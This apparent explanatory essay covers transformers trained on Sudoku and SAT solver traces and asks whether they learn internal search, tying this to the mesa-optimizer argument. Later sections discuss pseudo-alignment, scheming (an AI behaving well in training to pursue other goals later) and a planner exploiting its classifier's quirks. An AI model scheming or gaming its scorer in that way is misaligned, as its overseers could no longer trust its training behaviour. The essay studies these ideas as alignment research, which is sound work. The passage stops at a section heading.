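# What Sudoku and SAT models trained on solver traces show about prediction and internal search

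## Solver traces and two accounts of what a network learns from them

A transformer is the kind of neural network that underlies current language models. In its basic training, it reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and learns to predict the next one. Since 2024 several research groups have trained small transformers on *solver traces*, the step-by-step records of computer programs solving Sudoku puzzles and logic formulas. A network that learned by next-token prediction on these traces is a *trace-trained model*. These models work well. In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) trained a transformer with 42 million adjustable weights, tiny by current standards, that solves 98.9 percent of randomly generated Sudoku puzzles.

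It is harder to tell what such a network has learned than how well it scores. It may have learned a search procedure, a general method for trying options and rejecting those that fail, or it may have learned many shortcuts that each link a familiar pattern to its conclusion and together cover nearly every puzzle. The difference bears on a claim from AI safety research that training a large model to predict or imitate can produce an *inner optimizer* (or mesa-optimizer), a trained network that itself searches over options and scores them by an objective represented inside it. Puzzle networks are small enough to analyze in detail, and their makers know exactly what text they were trained on, which is not true of large language models.

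### Sudoku: candidates, singles and guesses

A Sudoku puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits filled in as clues. The solver fills the remaining cells so that each row, column and three-by-three box contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A proper puzzle has one solution. The rows, columns and boxes make 27 groups, and every cell belongs to three of them.

Most solving methods start from the *candidate set* of an empty cell, the digits that the cell could still hold:

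cand(r, c) = {1, …, 9} minus the digits already present in row r, in column c, or in the box around the cell.

A *naked single* is a cell with only one remaining candidate. For example, if a cell's row contains 1, 4 and 6, its column contains 2, 5 and 9, and its box contains 3 and 8, the cell must be 7. A *hidden single* is a digit that can go in only one cell of a row, column or box. If only one cell in a row can hold a 3, the 3 must go there, even if that cell has other candidates. Both rules give the correct digit as long as every earlier digit is correct.

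Experienced players know more elaborate patterns, such as the naked pair. If two cells in a group both have only the candidates 1 and 3, they must take those digits in some order, so both digits can be ruled out for every other cell in the group. Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, built their training data with a solver that uses seven strategies of this kind. Only the two singles put a digit in a cell, while the other five remove candidates so that a single can then apply.

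A program can solve Sudoku without the elaborate patterns because it can guess. Norvig's *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle* (2006) does this in about a page of code, using search and constraint propagation, which works out what the digits so far rule out. Solvers in this style apply the single rules until nothing more follows, pick a cell with as few candidates as possible, and try one of its candidates. If this leads to a contradiction, they undo everything since the guess and try the next candidate.

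Suppose the single rules have stalled, and row 8 contains R8C8 (row 8, column 8) with candidates 1 and 2, and R8C2 and R8C5, each with candidates 1 and 3. The solver guesses 1 in R8C8, which removes 1 from the other two cells. R8C2 is now a naked single and takes the 3, which leaves R8C5 with no candidates. The solver erases the 3 and the 1 and puts 2 in R8C8. A player who spots that R8C2 and R8C5 form a naked pair gets to the same 2 without guessing or reaching a dead end.

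Giannoulis and colleagues found that about 99.8 percent of randomly generated Sudoku boards need at most one guess. If the simple rules stall on one of these boards, the right guess lets them finish the grid. A guess with this property is called a *backdoor guess*. It must be a correct digit, since the solution is unique, but the rules often stall again a few cells after a correct guess, so many correct digits are not backdoors.

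### Logic formulas and the DPLL procedure

The other family of puzzles is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A formula contains variables x1, x2 and so on, each of which can be true or false, and the question is whether any choice of values makes the whole formula true. Solvers usually take the formula as a list of *clauses* joined by "and". Each clause is a few variables or negated variables (*literals*) joined by "or", so it needs only one true literal. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) uses 3-SAT, where a clause has at most three literals. SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete. Checking a proposed answer is quick, but nobody knows a method that finds answers quickly for every large formula. Sudoku generalised to n-by-n grids is also NP-complete.

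Assigning values to variables simplifies the formula. A clause that contains a true literal is satisfied and can be removed, and false literals can be removed from the remaining clauses. If a clause has only one literal left, that literal must be true, and setting it may leave other clauses with only one literal. This process is called *unit propagation*. If a clause loses all its literals, there is a conflict, and the values chosen so far cannot be part of any solution.

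The standard way to organise these steps is DPLL, a procedure from the early 1960s named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It deduces everything that unit propagation forces. If nothing more is forced and the formula is still undecided, it guesses a value for some variable. If it meets a conflict, it goes back to the latest guess it has not yet reversed and switches that variable to the opposite value. If no such guess remains, the formula has no solution.

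The example formula is (not x1 or x2) and (not x1 or not x2) and (x1 or x3). The columns below show what remains of each clause after each step.

| Step | not x1 or x2 | not x1 or not x2 | x1 or x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess x1 = true | x2 | not x2 | satisfied |
| Deduce x2 = true | satisfied | empty: conflict | satisfied |
| Backtrack, x1 = false | satisfied | satisfied | x3 |
| Deduce x3 = true | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

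Backtracking erases the value of x2 along with the guess that led to it. At the end x2 has no value, and the formula is true whichever value it takes.

A quicker method uses the first two clauses, which are identical except for the sign of x2. Whatever value x2 takes, one of them fails unless x1 is false. A solver with a rule for this pattern sets x1 to false immediately, just as the naked pair rule placed the 2 directly in R8C8. (Textbook DPLL also has a rule for variables that occur with only one sign, which the example omits because it would also settle this formula without a guess.) The final answer alone doesn't show whether the solver guessed and backtracked or used a pattern.

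A Sudoku puzzle becomes a SAT problem if we introduce one variable for each statement "this cell holds this digit", which makes 81 times 9, or 729 variables. One set of clauses requires each cell to hold some digit, another requires each digit to appear somewhere in each group, and a third forbids clashes. A naked single is then unit propagation on a clause of the first set, and a hidden single is unit propagation on a clause of the second. Solving Sudoku by singles, guesses and backtracking therefore amounts to running DPLL on these clauses, a comparison Giannoulis and colleagues also make.

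### From a solver's record to a trained network

To turn a run of DPLL into training text, researchers write down the formula and then the steps in order. For the formula above the trace reads:

assume x1 = T, deduce x2 = T, backtrack, x1 = F, deduce x3 = T, SAT

The traces of Pan and colleagues consist of assumptions, deductions and backtracking, and their last token is the verdict, either SAT or UNSAT.

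For Sudoku, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, use a vocabulary of 729 placement tokens, one for every digit in every cell, and a few markers. One marker closes the list of clues, *push* opens a guess, *pop* abandons a failed one, and *success* ends the trace. The dead end in row 8 comes out as:

(clues), (forced placements), push, R8C8=1, R8C2=3, pop, push, R8C8=2, (forced placements), success

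The *pop* cancels the two placements before it, but their tokens stay in the text, so anything that reads the trace later, including the network, has to work out which placements still stand. Other groups write traces differently. Giannoulis and colleagues encode a placement as a three-digit number (881 for a 1 in row 8, column 8), record how many guesses are open, and mark dead ends with a dedicated token. Shah and colleagues record only correct placements, in the order their solver found them, so their traces contain no guesses.

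Next-token training works the same way on these traces as on ordinary prose. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that comes next in the trace, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. The clues carry no penalty, because there is nothing to learn from predicting an arbitrary puzzle. In this plain form of training, the network receives neither the rules of Sudoku nor a reward for a finished grid, and is trained only to match the trace.

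The trained network solves a puzzle one token at a time. A *forward pass* is one run of the network from the text so far to a single predicted token. The Sudoku networks have eight layers. Each layer first brings information from earlier positions into every position (attention), then transforms each position separately. The numbers sent from one layer to the next are the network's *activations*. After the last layer, the program appends the highest-scoring token to the text and starts the next pass. Anything carried over from one pass to the next is determined by the text.

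An eight-layer network does the same amount of computation to fill an easy cell as to choose a guess that decides the whole grid. It can do much of that computation in parallel, though. Pan and colleagues hand-designed a seven-layer transformer that checks all clauses of a formula at once and finds every currently forced literal in one pass. When deductions form a chain, with x2 forced only after x1 has a value and x3 only after x2, their construction writes the first result into the text, which serves as working memory for later passes.

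### Written search and internal search

"Search" can mean two different things here. *Written search* happens in the tokens the model writes, so anyone can follow each guess, dead end and backtracking step. *Internal search* would happen in the activations. The network would compare several possible continuations within a forward pass and write only the one it chose.

A network can write out a search without searching internally. In the trace about row 8, when the solver is stuck, the network must write *push* and then some digit from the candidate set of some cell. After a placement, it must find what is now forced. When R8C5 has no candidates left, it must write *pop*, then look back to find the cell of the abandoned guess and choose a digit it has not yet tried there. Each of these steps requires reading the board and some bookkeeping, but none requires comparing the outcomes of different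 moves. The network together with its growing text does search, in the ordinary computer science sense, although no single pass does.

The reverse is at least conceivable. A network might test a 1 in R8C8 within its activations, compute that this would leave R8C5 with no candidates, and write R8C8=2 on its first attempt. The trace would show one correct placement, just as it would for a network that recognises naked pairs or one that guessed correctly between two candidates.

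*Look-ahead* falls between full internal search and no search. It is an internal representation of later moves that affects the choice of the present one. For example, a network could represent the next forced placement after a guess and use it in deciding whether to make that guess, without comparing the guess with any alternative. Internal search requires look-ahead, but look-ahead alone is far from full search.

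### A search procedure, a bundle of shortcuts, or something between

On the first account, the network has learned a procedure that it reuses across puzzles. It tracks the state of the problem, generates options, tests them against the constraints and drops those that fail. In the modest version of this account, the network searches only in its written output, where it has learned to run something like DPLL. Pan and colleagues come close to this version when they conclude that their models have very likely learned reasoning procedures that apply to all formulas with the same number of variables as the training data. In the ambitious version, the search happens inside the forward pass. This is the version that matters for inner optimizers, and it needs much more evidence.

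Shah and colleagues see signs of a "strong reasoning engine" in the weights of their Sudoku model because simple classifiers could read the candidate sets of cells from its activations. Their model must do more inside each pass than one that can write out guesses and backtrack, since its training text shows only the digits and none of the eliminations that led to them. But every method starts from candidate sets, so finding them doesn't show which method the model uses. A search needs them to know which digits to try, and a method that detects naked singles needs them to recognize when a cell has only one candidate left.

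The second account holds that the network is a collection of *deduction shortcuts*, learned rules that map a recognised pattern directly to a conclusion without comparing alternatives. In Sudoku, the small number of basic patterns suggests that these shortcuts need not be shallow or amount to memorised puzzles. A naked single can occur in 81 places, one per cell, and a hidden single can occur in 243 ways, one for each of nine digits in each of 27 groups. Adding a detector per cell for "no candidates left" brings the total to 405 patterns. A network of the size used in these studies has 3,456 hidden units in the second half of each layer, or 27,648 over eight layers. That is enough for a full set of detectors, with many units left over for pairs, triplets and rarer patterns.

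The backdoor result makes the shortcut account hard to dismiss based on test scores alone. If the simple rules and one good guess finish 99.8 percent of random boards, then a network that has learned those rules, tends to guess in promising cells and can start over will also finish nearly all of them. Both the shortcut account and the search account predict an accuracy of 98.9 percent. High scores show that the network has learned something, but they do little to distinguish the two accounts.

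Work on the inside of a Sudoku network suggests a third account that combines parts of both. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that the middle layers of their model represent, for each digit and each of the 27 groups, whether the digit is already present there. These 243 yes-or-no facts determine the candidates for any cell. In the last layer they found 91 units that each respond when one particular cell is down to its last candidate, and that push the network to fill that cell. The network therefore has a shared representation of the constraints, available to any rule, and separate rule detectors that use it. The shared representation looks like the state-tracking half of a search procedure, but the detectors look like shortcuts, since each cell has its own one or two and they don't weigh options.

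This in-between account fits naked singles, the most common forced placement and the case they examined in detail. It leaves open what the network does when no rule applies and it has to guess, which is where a search procedure, if the network has one, would be useful.

### Signs that would separate the accounts

If a network learned a general procedure rather than a bundle of shortcuts, it should also solve puzzles unlike those in training. Pan and colleagues found that their SAT models kept nearly all their accuracy on formulas from a different random distribution with the same number of variables, but lost it quickly on formulas with more variables. The success is weaker evidence for a procedure than it seems, because a clause with one literal left looks the same in either distribution, so a good detector for such clauses would transfer too. The failure doesn't rule out a procedure, because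 even the transformer they built by hand to run DPLL has to grow with the number of variables it must handle. A trained network of fixed size could have learned DPLL properly for small formulas and still fail on larger ones.

The size test can't be run on Sudoku in the usual format, because the vocabulary has no token for a cell in row 10. Changing the rules, for instance by also forbidding repeats on the diagonals, is a poor substitute. A SAT model is given its constraints in the prompt, but a Sudoku model has them built into its weights and is given no information about a new one. If it keeps following the old rules, its method may still be general within them.

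Another way to look for search is to measure effort, since search takes more steps on harder problems and a written trace records those steps. Pan and colleagues ran their hand-built model on random formulas and found that the trace never exceeded 8p · 2^(0.08p) tokens for p variables. At 20 variables that is about 485 tokens, against a theoretical worst case of p · 2^(p+1), or roughly 42 million. Traces still get longer as p increases, because some formulas need more guesses. A trained model's traces will grow in the same way, but the model can learn this by imitating a solver whose traces grow. A forward pass always has the same number of layers, so it has no such growth to measure. The best one can do there is plot errors against difficulty, which depends on the solver. Shah and colleagues rate their test puzzles by how much a separate backtracking solver had to guess, and warn that even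 a puzzle rated only 0.5 can require patterns well beyond simple scanning.

Errors can also be evidence of how a network works. If it is a set of rule detectors, its mistakes should be concentrated on particular rules, the ones that were rare in training or that involve many cells at once. If it searches, mistakes should become more common as the number of options and the depth of the consequences increase, whatever the rule involved. Shah and colleagues found that most of their model's errors came from choosing a cell that it could not yet solve. It seldom put a wrong digit in a cell once they told it which cell to fill next. This could reflect a weak search for the next cell or patchy coverage by detectors. Two confounds make errors harder to interpret. Solvers try easy rules first, so rules that involve many cells also appear less often in the training text. And one wrong digit corrupts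 the board for every later step, so only the first mistake in each puzzle is useful evidence of its cause.

The remaining signs require examining the network's activations. Researchers can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to read a concept from the activations, to test whether they already represent moves that the model will write later. In Sudoku, a positive result can mislead because boards often contain several forced placements at once. Kniazev and Fijalkow counted 1,073,757 naked singles in 487,725 board states, or about 2.2 per state, and the solver writes them one after another in random order. A probe that finds the fifth move at the time of the first may therefore have found a cell that could already be solved. To count as look-ahead, the later move must depend on a choice that the model has not yet made, such as the 3 in R8C2 that follows only if R8C8 takes the 1.

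Probes can also miss information that a network represents. Kniazev and Fijalkow's probes for the digit in each cell reached only about 80 percent accuracy, but their probes for which digits each row, column and box contains were perfect. The first result alone would have suggested that the network represents the board imprecisely. A failed probe for future moves could likewise mean that the network represents them in a form the probe didn't test for. Even a successful probe wouldn't show that the network uses the information.

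An *intervention* addresses that last problem by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes with them. Kniazev and Fijalkow edited their model's activations so that a digit seemed to be already present in a cell's row, column and box, and the model's top prediction changed in 99 percent of cases. So the model uses its representation of the current board. A test of internal search would have to edit the model's representation of the consequences of one branch. Before the guess in row 8, the activations would have to encode something like "a 1 here leaves R8C5 empty". The experimenter would remove that information, leave the rest of the board unchanged, and check whether the model now guesses the 1.

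Editing the network's representation of an imagined board, then checking whether its choice changes, comes closest to separating the two accounts, but it is also the easiest experiment to get wrong. The edit may also disturb the representation of the present board, which could itself change the choice. It may also push the activations into a state that no real puzzle produces. If the choice doesn't change, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, or the experimenter may have edited the wrong place. Even a clean positive result would show only that the consequences of one option influence the choice. An inner optimizer would also have to weigh those consequences against those of other options, using an objective of its own.

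## The argument that accurate prediction produces an inner optimizer

The case for expecting internal search in neural networks is older than the Sudoku experiments and concerns much larger systems. In outline, a network that gets good enough at predicting what planners write will end up planning too, possibly toward an objective that nobody gave it. Several authors built up this argument from 2019 onward, and its steps are easier to judge separately:

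1. Agents who plan produce much of the text that language models learn from.
2. To predict such text well, a network has to reproduce the results of the planning behind it.
3. A compact, general search procedure does this more cheaply than a large stock of special rules.
4. Training finds that procedure.
5. The procedure carries an objective, which may differ from the objective of training.

Some of these steps could be true while others are false. For example, a network might use a large stock of rules to reproduce the results of planning, in which case premises 1 and 2 would be true but the conclusion would be false.

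### Optimizers, mesa-optimizers and their objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) supplied the terms used in this argument. It defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. Its human designer searched among possible tools and chose one that works.

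Training a neural network is a search in this sense, because gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step) looks through possible weights for ones that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent the *base optimizer* and its criterion the *base objective*, which for a trace-trained model is a low value of the penalty −log p. If gradient descent produces a network that runs its own search, that network is a *mesa-optimizer* (*mesa* is used as the opposite of *meta*), and the criterion it uses to rank options is its *mesa-objective*. Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to give good results in training.

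The mesa-optimizer is the whole network, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing a smaller agent inside it. They also distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioral objective*, the goal an observer would infer from watching the system. Any system has a behavioral objective, even a bottle cap. A network that solves Sudoku behaves as if its goal were to complete grids, whether or not it internally ranks options.

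In the row 8 example, a unit that detects naked singles would not be an optimizer, because it does not compare options. A forward pass would be an optimizer if it tried both 1 and 2 in R8C8, counted the cells that each would leave without candidates, and wrote the digit with the lower count. That count would be its mesa-objective. Search written out as text is harder to classify, because the network and its growing text together come close to meeting the definition even if the network alone does not.

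### Predicting text that planners wrote

Few would dispute premise 1. People wrote most of the text that early language models learned from, and people plan when they write. Premise 2 needs an argument, because we can often guess what a planner will do without planning anything ourselves. Hubinger and colleagues offer premise 2 as a possibility, since predicting human choices might require running something like human judgment, including its motives. A system that can reason about other optimizers could then use the same machinery to do its own optimizing. This could happen even when the task doesn't mention people, because a model of people may help predict any data that people generated.

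In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) gave the best-known defense, arguing that it can take more ability to predict a text than to write it. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models.) Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its two factors. Making the list is easy, because it only requires picking primes and multiplying them, but a network predicting the list sees each product first and has to factor it, which is far harder when the primes are large. Similarly, the results section of a scientific paper is written after the experiment has been run, while the network has to predict the results without running it. The network may also have to continue, on the fly, a rap battle that someone spent an hour writing.

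The Sudoku traces of Shah and colleagues, which leave out the solver's eliminations, are a modest case of this.

Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays a person so accurately that she makes that person's mistakes, without being error-prone herself. In this analogy, the network does any planning, and the character it writes is a role it plays. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human and that networks probably won't solve it by thinking the way humans do. This claim about difficulty supports premise 2, but it includes nothing about a search procedure or a mesa-objective.

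Critics accepted that the prediction task has no ceiling at human ability, but objected that we can infer little from this about what any given network will learn. The objection is fair. A network that can't factor large numbers predicts slightly worse on the few pages where factoring matters, and its training may end long before it is worth learning to factor for those pages. The primes example shows that the training objective would reward the ability, but whether a network acquires it depends on the resources this takes, which premise 3 addresses.

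Yudkowsky's closing line rejects the word "simulators" along with "imitators". On the simulator view, which gained followers after GPT-3, a language model resembles the laws of physics, and the characters in its text (*simulacra*) resemble things that obey those laws. Physics governs every move of a chess player but has no goal of winning the game. Similarly, one network can write a smuggler's plan for crossing a border and then the customs officer's plan for catching him. On this view, the optimizer is something the network simulates, with whatever goal the prompt implies, and it disappears when the scene changes.

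Supporters of this view also argue from the training method. In basic training, the network predicts the next token of existing texts. Its output never becomes part of its next input, and the penalty for each prediction doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. So training doesn't reward the network for steering a text toward passages that are easy to predict, though we would expect an agent that cared about predicting accurately to do this.

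If this is right, premises 1 and 2 can be true without the network having any goal. The characters could still cause harm, because software that acts on what a capable simulated planner writes will carry out its plans. The view also assumes that the network has become only a faithful predictor, and premise 5 is a reason to doubt that. Yudkowsky objects that working out who is speaking, well enough to predict their next word, is harder than speaking as that person. If so, much of the difficult thinking would take place outside the character.

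A model trained on solver traces can be a simulator in the plain sense that it writes what a solver would write, including wrong guesses. The search in its output is the solver's search.

### What a general search would save

Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-optimizers when tasks are diverse, training favors compact solutions, and the system around the network does not already perform search.

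They explain the effect of diversity with a small model. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit cuts the set of remaining possibilities in half. Training has P bits to spend, and there are N situations, each of which requires a completely different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search whenever it runs costs f(x). Training spreads the rest of its budget over the N situations, while the network can apply its own search in full to whichever situation it meets. Each situation therefore receives

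(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Suppose, for illustration, that P is 100 and f(x) is x². With two situations the best choice is x = 1, and search hardly matters, because each situation gets 50.5 bits instead of the 50 it would get without any. With ten situations the best x is 5, for 12.5 bits instead of 10. With twenty, the whole budget goes into building the search, and each situation gets 10 bits instead of 5.

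Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and admit that N is vague, since there are several ways to divide an environment into situations. In Sudoku, N depends heavily on the division. Nearly every random grid is new to the network, which suggests an enormous N. But the same 405 basic patterns recur across grids, so the network can reuse a detector for one of them in grid after grid. N is small if it counts the rules a solver needs, and search then has little advantage under the toy model.

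Another argument is based on compactness. A network that has to find its way through one long maze could store every turn, or it could store a general method for finding paths, which takes less space. A training process that favors short descriptions might produce the general method even though the network was trained on only one maze. Similarly, chess and Go have a vast number of positions, but one strategy, tree search guided by judgment, works on all of them.

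In the strongest chess and Go programs of the time, programmers wrote the tree search by hand and the network evaluated positions. A network inside such a program gains less from learning a second search. But a network that can store intermediate results can compute for longer, which gives it more room to search. A solver trace has both effects. It stores the results of earlier steps, but it also lets the model try a guess in the text, so the model gains less from trying it in its activations.

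Short programs can be slow, though, which is a problem for premise 3. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that search uses computation and memory inefficiently. A program that searches is short because it does so much of its work while it runs. A transformer has a fixed amount of computation for each token, and searching leaves less of it for better rules. Hubinger and colleagues concede part of this. They expect pressure toward fast networks to work against mesa-optimizers, and they think collections of finely tuned rules suit the many systems whose training uses far more computation than a single run.

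NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, add a reason specific to transformers. Each layer has its own weights and can't pass information back to itself, so a network that needs the same subroutine at several stages has to learn it several times. In row 8, testing a 1 in R8C8 takes two deductions in sequence, since R8C2 must become 3 before R8C5 runs out of candidates. An ordinary program would call one deduction routine twice, but a transformer doing this in a single pass would need one copy of the routine in a lower layer and another in a higher layer. The naked pair rule gives the same digit by recognizing one pattern.

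That doesn't rule out search, because search need not mean listing moves and checking each one. NicholasKees and janus point out that chess masters see groups of pieces as units and look for threats that any good plan has to address, which shrinks the problem before they consider particular moves. A network could search over a few such constraints even if it could not search over complete solutions, and an experimenter who looked only for candidate solutions in its activations would miss this kind of search.

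Their post treats the optimizer as part of the network's own computation, with no role for simulated characters. It also predicts that a general search should take its target as a separate input, so that changing the target redirects the rest of the computation. A bundle of rules would have no separate target to change. They don't claim that transformers contain a general search, and *Searching for Search* allows that a transformer may be "a giant bag of heuristics".

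### Whether gradient descent gets there

Even if a search procedure would be the best solution, gradient descent might never reach it. It improves a network by small steps, and each step has to lower the penalty, at least roughly. Hubinger and colleagues note that a large part of a search algorithm might have to be in place before it helps at all. To search inside a pass, the network has to propose options, work out what follows from each, score the results and act on the scores, and most of these abilities help little alone. By contrast, a detector for naked singles in one cell improves predictions as soon as it exists, even if the network has no detectors for the other 80 cells.

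Keeping track of candidates is an exception, because rules and search both need it. A network could learn to do this for the rules and later use it for something more general. Kniazev and Fijalkow found a shared record of rows, columns and boxes, which is the kind of component this would require. However, a network that only ever used the record for the rules would also have this kind of component.

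Defenders of premise 4 appeal to a bias toward simplicity. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their data even without a penalty for complexity. A common explanation is that simple functions correspond to more settings of the weights, so training is more likely to find one. But a function is a mapping from inputs to outputs, so a search procedure and a set of rules that always give the same answers compute the same function, and a bias toward simple functions doesn't favor either one. The defenders need a bias toward simple mechanisms, and there is less evidence for that.

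Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions for mesa-optimization were very poorly understood and that they expected it mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also noted that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer, partly because "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

### An objective of its own

Suppose that gradient descent does produce a network that searches. Hubinger and colleagues describe the relation between the two objectives as follows, with θ for the weights, π for a policy (a way of behaving) and E for the average over the training data:

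θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The second part assumes that the network behaves optimally for its own mesa-objective. The first part shows that training judges only behavior. Gradient descent therefore can't distinguish between two mesa-objectives that produce the same behavior in training. For example, an agent might learn to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" would earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may competently go to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere.

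They also think that pseudo-alignment is the likelier outcome when many objectives fit the training data equally well, because there are many more ways to be pseudo-aligned than to have the right objective. Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, made a similar counting argument for *scheming*, where an AI behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. He reasoned that very many goals could motivate a schemer, while a model that gets high reward without scheming needs fairly specific ones.

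Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always memorize their training data and fail on new data. In adding four-digit numbers, for example, there are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all the assignments that are right on a training set of 992 problems are wrong almost everywhere else, yet networks trained on those 992 problems generalize to new ones. Solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data are easy to reach deliberately. Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to be nearly perfect on their training data while scoring below 53 percent on new data, where guessing gives 50. Ordinary training reached a nearby solution that scored 98.5 percent on new data.

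Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to prefer one. Its answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divided them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event would have a probability of one half.

In the discussion below *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, defenders of counting answered that simple functions should get more weight than complex ones. Weighted this way, the count correctly predicts that networks generalize, and they argued that it still predicts wrong goals, because most simple goals are not the ones we want. A skeptic replied that the conclusion then depends on the weighting and the counting adds nothing. He pointed to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) in which a game-playing network learned to go right instead of collecting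 a coin, because the coin had always been at the right end of the level during training. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem.

Premise 5 therefore depends on which objectives training tends to produce, and counting the objectives that fit can't settle that without evidence about how networks generalize. The fact that many objectives fit doesn't imply that training probably produced a wrong one, but the exchange doesn't show that a mesa-objective would match the base objective either.

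Belrose and Pope's second objection would apply even to a network that searches. They describe a hospital planning system that asks a language model for N possible plans, has a classifier estimate how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This system fits the definition of an optimizer, but its behavior still depends heavily on which plans the language model tends to propose. With a very large N, Belrose and Pope expect plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating. They don't expect plans that involve blackmailing the hospital, because nothing in the classifier's training would give such plans an extreme score.

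The hospital example shows that a system can search toward a score without having a coherent goal in the world. It doesn't show that inner objectives are safe, since a hospital that never operates is still a bad outcome. Hubinger and colleagues had already acknowledged this gap in a footnote, where they assumed that search is enough to make coherent objectives likely but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

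### Which premises a puzzle can test

Puzzle experiments can test premises 3 and 4. To test the claim that search takes up less of a network than rules do, researchers can estimate how much of a network the known rules for finishing a grid take up. They can also vary the puzzles or the number of layers to see where rules stop being enough. To test the claim that training finds a search procedure, they can look for one inside the trained network.

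Puzzle experiments can't test premises 1 and 2, because the researchers set both by design. The text comes from a program built to search, and the researchers decide how much of that search to leave out of the trace. The results don't show how much planning goes into an email or a novel, or how much of either a network could predict from habit and style.

These experiments mostly can't test premise 5 either. A network that scored its guesses by whether they lead to a contradiction would have a mesa-objective. This would differ from the base objective wherever the solver's record runs into a dead end that the network could have avoided, and an experiment could detect the difference. But this objective would be about digits in a grid, while the worry behind premise 5 is about objectives that concern things beyond the text and affect behavior in situations unlike training.

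Even if premises 3 and 4 hold, finding internal search in a Sudoku network would be stronger evidence for the argument than finding none would be against it. Simple rules and an occasional guess solve almost every random grid, so a network that never searches within a forward pass may just not have needed to. If a network did search internally, gradient descent would have built a search even though rules would have been enough.

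## What theory allows and what a solver trace rewards

A trained network may lack internal search because a transformer of its size can't search in one pass, or because searching would not have reduced its loss on the training text. Proofs about transformers show what a network of a given size can compute. How much searching reduces the loss depends on how the loss is defined and on how much of the solver's work the trace contains, which differs considerably between research groups.

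### A hand-built transformer that runs DPLL

Pan and colleagues designed a transformer by hand and proved that, for any number of variables p and clauses c, a transformer with 7 layers and 5 attention heads per layer can correctly decide whether any 3-SAT formula up to that size is satisfiable. (Attention heads are attention operations that run in parallel within a layer.) The network has O(p²) weights, meaning their number grows at most in proportion to p². It reaches a verdict within p · 2^(p+1) steps, writing one token per step.

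That bound is roughly the number of steps exhaustive guessing would take. A tree of p true-or-false guesses has fewer than 2^(p+1) nodes, and the network may have to write up to p values at each. For 10 variables this makes 20,480 steps. Unit propagation usually prunes most of the tree, and in the paper's tests the number of steps stayed within 8p · 2^(0.08p), or about 139 for 10 variables. The paper says in one place that this limit held for "most formulas" and in another that it held for every formula tested. Either way, the tests used random formulas with 4 to 20 variables, and a harder formula could need far more steps.

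The construction works because the logical checks reduce to counting. Pan and colleagues represent a clause as a list of 2p zeros and ones, with a one for each literal in the clause, and the current assignment as a list of the same length, with a one for each literal that isn't yet false. The dot product of the two lists is the number of literals that could still make the clause true. A count of 0 means there is a conflict, and a count of 1 means the remaining literal has to be true.

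In the example formula from the first section, (not x1 or x2) and (not x1 or not x2) and (x1 or x3), the guess x1 = true makes only the literal "not x1" false. The clauses then have 1, 1 and 2 literals that are not false, and the first two clauses require x2 to be both true and false. If the network writes x2 = true, the counts on the next pass are 1, 0 and 2, and the 0 makes it backtrack.

An attention head can make all these comparisons in parallel. It scores every earlier position and, in the idealized form that the proof uses, reads only from the position or positions with the highest score. Pan and colleagues set each clause's score to minus its count and add a dummy position with a fixed score of −0.5. A clause with a count of 0 scores 0, and every other clause scores −1 or lower, so the head reads from a clause if any clause is in conflict and from the dummy otherwise. Another head,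 with its dummy at −1.5, finds the clauses with a count of 1 and collects their literals. Because the heads check all the clauses in parallel, the bound on written steps doesn't depend on the number of clauses.

Only the fifth layer does this logic. The four layers below it find the clause boundaries, the latest guess and the latest backtrack, and add up the literals in each clause. The last two layers prepare a decision, and the network writes the first item that applies from a fixed list:

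1. SAT, if every clause is satisfied.
2. UNSAT, if there is a conflict and no guess left to reverse.
3. A backtrack marker, if there is any other conflict.
4. After a backtrack, the values that still stand, copied one by one, and then the latest guess with its sign flipped.
5. A forced literal.
6. A guess marker, and then some variable that has no value yet.

A search procedure would have to choose at the last item, but this network hardly does. It doesn't compare variables or work out where a guess would lead. Although the construction never errs, it searches only in the text, not within any single pass. The theorem proves that a small transformer can do written search, and can do it perfectly without any internal search.

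### Why existence doesn't settle what training finds

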